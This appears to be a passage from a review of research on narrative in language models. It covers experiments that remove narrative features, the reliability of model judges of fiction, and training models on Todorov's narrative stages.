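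Switching these features off made the model worse at predicting the next word, especially in texts with high narrativity. It also changed what the models wrote. The table shows the average change in the ratings of generated text, compared with switching off the same number of random features:

| Model and features removed | Agency | Event sequencing | World building |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, narrative features | −1.53 | −1.20 | −1.03 |
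| Llama 3.1 8B, random features | −0.06 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| Gemma 2 2B, narrative features | −1.86 | −1.40 | −1.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B, random features | −0.36 | −0.44 | −0.36 |

These ratings came from model judges, but three of the researchers also compared 90 pairs of Llama's outputs without knowing which was which. In 78 pairs, at least two of the three judged the text with random features removed to be more like a narrative.

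The researchers also removed each dimension's features separately. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama without its agency features gave general advice that included the phrase "requires patience". Without its event features, it wrote about a boy called John who has a flat tire and wants to go to the park, but nothing happens. Removing the world-building features had no selective effect on world building.

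Reading also got worse, though less dramatically. On an English version of the Story Cloze Test, removing the narrative features lowered Gemma's score by 9.1 percentage points more than removing random ones did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more. Both models also got worse at questions about personal blog stories, with no comparable loss on science questions. In Russian, Chinese and Hindi, Gemma's story completion declined clearly but Llama's didn't. Tests of whether the models favour false or unsupported answers gave mixed results.

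This is better evidence of a link than a correlation across models, because the researchers changed the features and both abilities declined. But the two tasks are similar, because the researchers scored the reading tests by which answer had the highest probability under the model, and a model also uses such probabilities to write. Damage to its predictions about narrative text should therefore affect both.

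Some of the features respond to emotional experiences or physical spaces, but one of the strongest in Gemma responds to punctuation and sentence endings. Removing the features made the generated text worse in general as well as less narrative. The researchers also warn that it would be circular to test sense-making with narrative tasks and then conclude that narrative is a resource for sense-making.

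None of this measures merit, because removing the features turns stories into explanations, not good stories into bad ones. The researchers leave the opposite experiment, strengthening the features, for future work. If that also improved reading scores and made readers like the stories more, it would support the original argument much better.

### Models as judges of stories

A judge has to understand a story and also value the right things in it, so even an excellent reader could be a poor judge. Chakrabarty and colleagues' early study, *Art or Artifice?*, found no positive correlation between models' judgments and people's, as Chhun and colleagues report. It also found that stories by models passed fewer tests of creativity than stories by people.

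Chhun and colleagues had four models rate 1,056 short stories for relevance to the prompt, coherence, empathy, surprise, engagement and complexity. People had already rated the stories, most of which came from older systems such as GPT-2.

They measured agreement with Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For individual stories, Beluga-13B's average correlation with people was 0.25. Ignoring ties, that means the model and people ordered about 62% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% for guessing. For systems' average scores, the correlation was 0.70, or about 85% of pairs. Human raters averaged 0.73 on the same measure.

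Averaging over many stories cancels much of the noise in individual ratings, so a judge can rank systems well and still be unreliable about any one story. The ranking was also fairly easy, because the systems ranged from barely coherent ones to human writers. Ranking systems of similar quality would probably be harder.

Beluga's ratings were also very consistent when it rated the same story three times, far more than ratings from different people, but this is only weak evidence that they were accurate. Of its explanations for the ratings, 31% contained claims that the story didn't support.

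Lin, Zheng and Wang (2026) point out that Ismayilzada and colleagues (2024) tested only four stories per model. For their own, much larger benchmark, *WebNovelBench*, they had 24 models write chapters from synopses of Chinese web novels. DeepSeek-V3 scored the results on eight criteria, including literary devices, sensory detail, distinctive dialogue and consistent characters. Each model then got a percentile based on scores for 4,000 human-written web novels.

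The best model, Qwen3-235B, reached the 99.9th percentile, and nine others were above the 96th. These figures probably make the models look better than they are. The writing prompt listed the eight criteria, which the human novelists never saw. Two of the criteria also depend partly on how often a text uses literary devices and sensory description. Rohrbacher and colleagues found that models tend to supply plenty of atmosphere anyway, and Qwen scored more than 4.5 out of 5 on both criteria.

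Lin and colleagues checked the rankings with three human annotators, who used the same criteria on three groups of five models. The average rank correlation was 0.93. This is close agreement, since swapping two neighbouring models in a group of five gives a correlation of 0.90. It shows that people and the judge apply the criteria similarly, but it doesn't show that readers would enjoy the same stories. Lin and colleagues report that Xie, Cohn and Lau (2023) had already found that models could approach human quality, but that their stories often lacked originality and suspense, neither of which is covered by the eight criteria.

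*SAGE* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) assessed more literary qualities, such as how a story represents culture, emotion and philosophical questions. Its model-based evaluation ranked 50 canonical stories above 30 pulp stories, and the pulp stories above 20 stories by language models. The gap was smaller for emotion than for culture or philosophy.

They ran the evaluation once from the text of each story and once from its title and reputation. The scores were almost the same, which they count as a sign of robustness. It could equally mean that the scores don't depend on the story's text. If the judge recognizes a classic from its opening lines, it may be scoring the reputation both times. High agreement between repeated evaluations wouldn't reveal this problem, but testing the judge on new stories by unknown authors might.

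Newer studies disagree about how well model judges match people. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini rate passages that models wrote to fill gaps in stories, and two people rated 300 of them. The paper reports only a small gap between human–human and human–model agreement, but it measured the first with Cohen's kappa, which usually counts exact matches, and the second with Spearman's correlation, which depends only on order. A judge that always scored one point too high could have a perfect Spearman correlation and a very low kappa.

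*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model judge's scores differed from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity. The judge systematically favoured machine-written stories, even without information about who wrote them. That bias would be especially harmful when comparing human and machine fiction. Both judges in Chhun and colleagues' writing experiment also rated the newer models' stories above the human ones, so that result needs checking with human readers.

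A good test of judges would remove easy cues such as length and grammatical mistakes. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) includes 263 pairs of texts that are matched for length and free of grammatical mistakes. Trained professionals scored the texts for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The benchmark includes only pairs with a clear enough winner, so it can't show how a judge handles stories that divide readers. Some pairs are advertisements or functional documents, so a judge's score on fiction should be reported separately.

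### Do criteria from narrative theory help?

The evidence is mixed on whether breaking quality into specific criteria makes judges more accurate. When Chhun and colleagues gave their judges the detailed guidelines that the human raters had used, the judges agreed less with people. Those guidelines weren't narrative theory, but the result suggests that more instructions don't always help. Sun and colleagues' causal graphs slightly improved ChatGPT's ratings.

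Separate criteria may also measure much the same thing. In *WebNovelBench*, a single underlying factor explained 75.6% of the variation in the eight scores. Lin and colleagues interpret this factor as overall narrative quality, but it could be a halo effect, in which a judge's high opinion of the prose raises its scores on every criterion. Researchers could test for this by damaging one aspect of a story, for example by making all the characters speak the same way, and checking whether only the dialogue score falls.

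The most encouraging result comes from *Retell, Reward, Repeat*, in which Liu and colleagues count Todorov's stages in very short stories. The annotators' combined ratings for these counts had a reliability of 0.64, where 1 is perfect. In an earlier study by Chhun and colleagues, reliability averaged 0.40 across six broader criteria. The comparison is rough because the stories were different and Liu and colleagues did their own annotation.

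Surprisingly, their logic ratings were the least reliable, at 0.36. Even when a concept is precise in theory, annotators can disagree about what a sentence implies. In one story, Evan goes to buy a bicycle, forgets his money, then looks for something else he can afford. Two annotators found nothing illogical, but the third objected that someone without money can't afford anything.

These studies don't settle whether theory improves on a general score. To find out, researchers would need to have the same judge rate the same stories twice, once for overall quality and once on theory-based criteria, then compare both sets of ratings with the preferences of readers who had seen neither. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses a rubric that includes tellability and coherence, but doesn't validate it against human judgments and says that anyone using it to measure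 quality should do so first.

### Training a model on a theory

A measure needs to be more reliable when it is used as a training goal, because the model learns whatever raises the score. Liu and colleagues used their count of Todorov's stages as a training goal. For each prompt, the model writes 16 versions of a story. A judge model scores each version for its stages, and training makes the model more likely to write like the higher-scoring versions. A penalty discourages very long answers.

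A different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, evaluated the results. It rated each story from 1 to 3 for being logical, connected and complete, and the lowest of the three ratings counted as the story's quality:

| Writer | Stage score (maximum 5) | Quality (maximum 3) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 4.72 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, before → after | 4.35 → 4.73 | 2.08 → 2.55 |
| Qwen3 8B, before → after | 4.55 → 4.89 | 1.94 → 2.52 |
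| Olmo 3 7B, before → after | 4.33 → 4.90 | 2.22 → 2.43 |

Quality improved for all three models, although the reward counted only stages. It improved more than when Liu and colleagues rewarded overall quality directly, which produced scores of 2.40, 2.02 and 2.33. A different judge supplied each reward, so although the larger improvement seems to support the theory, it may have occurred only because the stage judge was better at its task.

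After training, all three models scored above people on stages and below them on quality, so the stage score was no longer a good guide to what the stories lacked. It also had little room left to rise, and a model could still raise it with easy additions. Adding the sentence "Ana realized what had happened and tried to put it right" to Ana's story would raise its stage score from 4 to 5 by adding an attempt, but most readers would probably prefer the story without it.

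Evaluating with a second judge is a sensible safeguard, but it catches only flaws that the two judges don't share. If both favour machine-written prose, training could exaggerate the habits of such prose while both scores rise. Liu and colleagues ran only one preference test with a human reader, and it was too small to rule this out.

A safer procedure would be to save copies of the model throughout training and have outside readers compare stories from different copies without knowing which came first. If the stage score kept rising after readers stopped preferring the newer stories, developers would know when to stop training.
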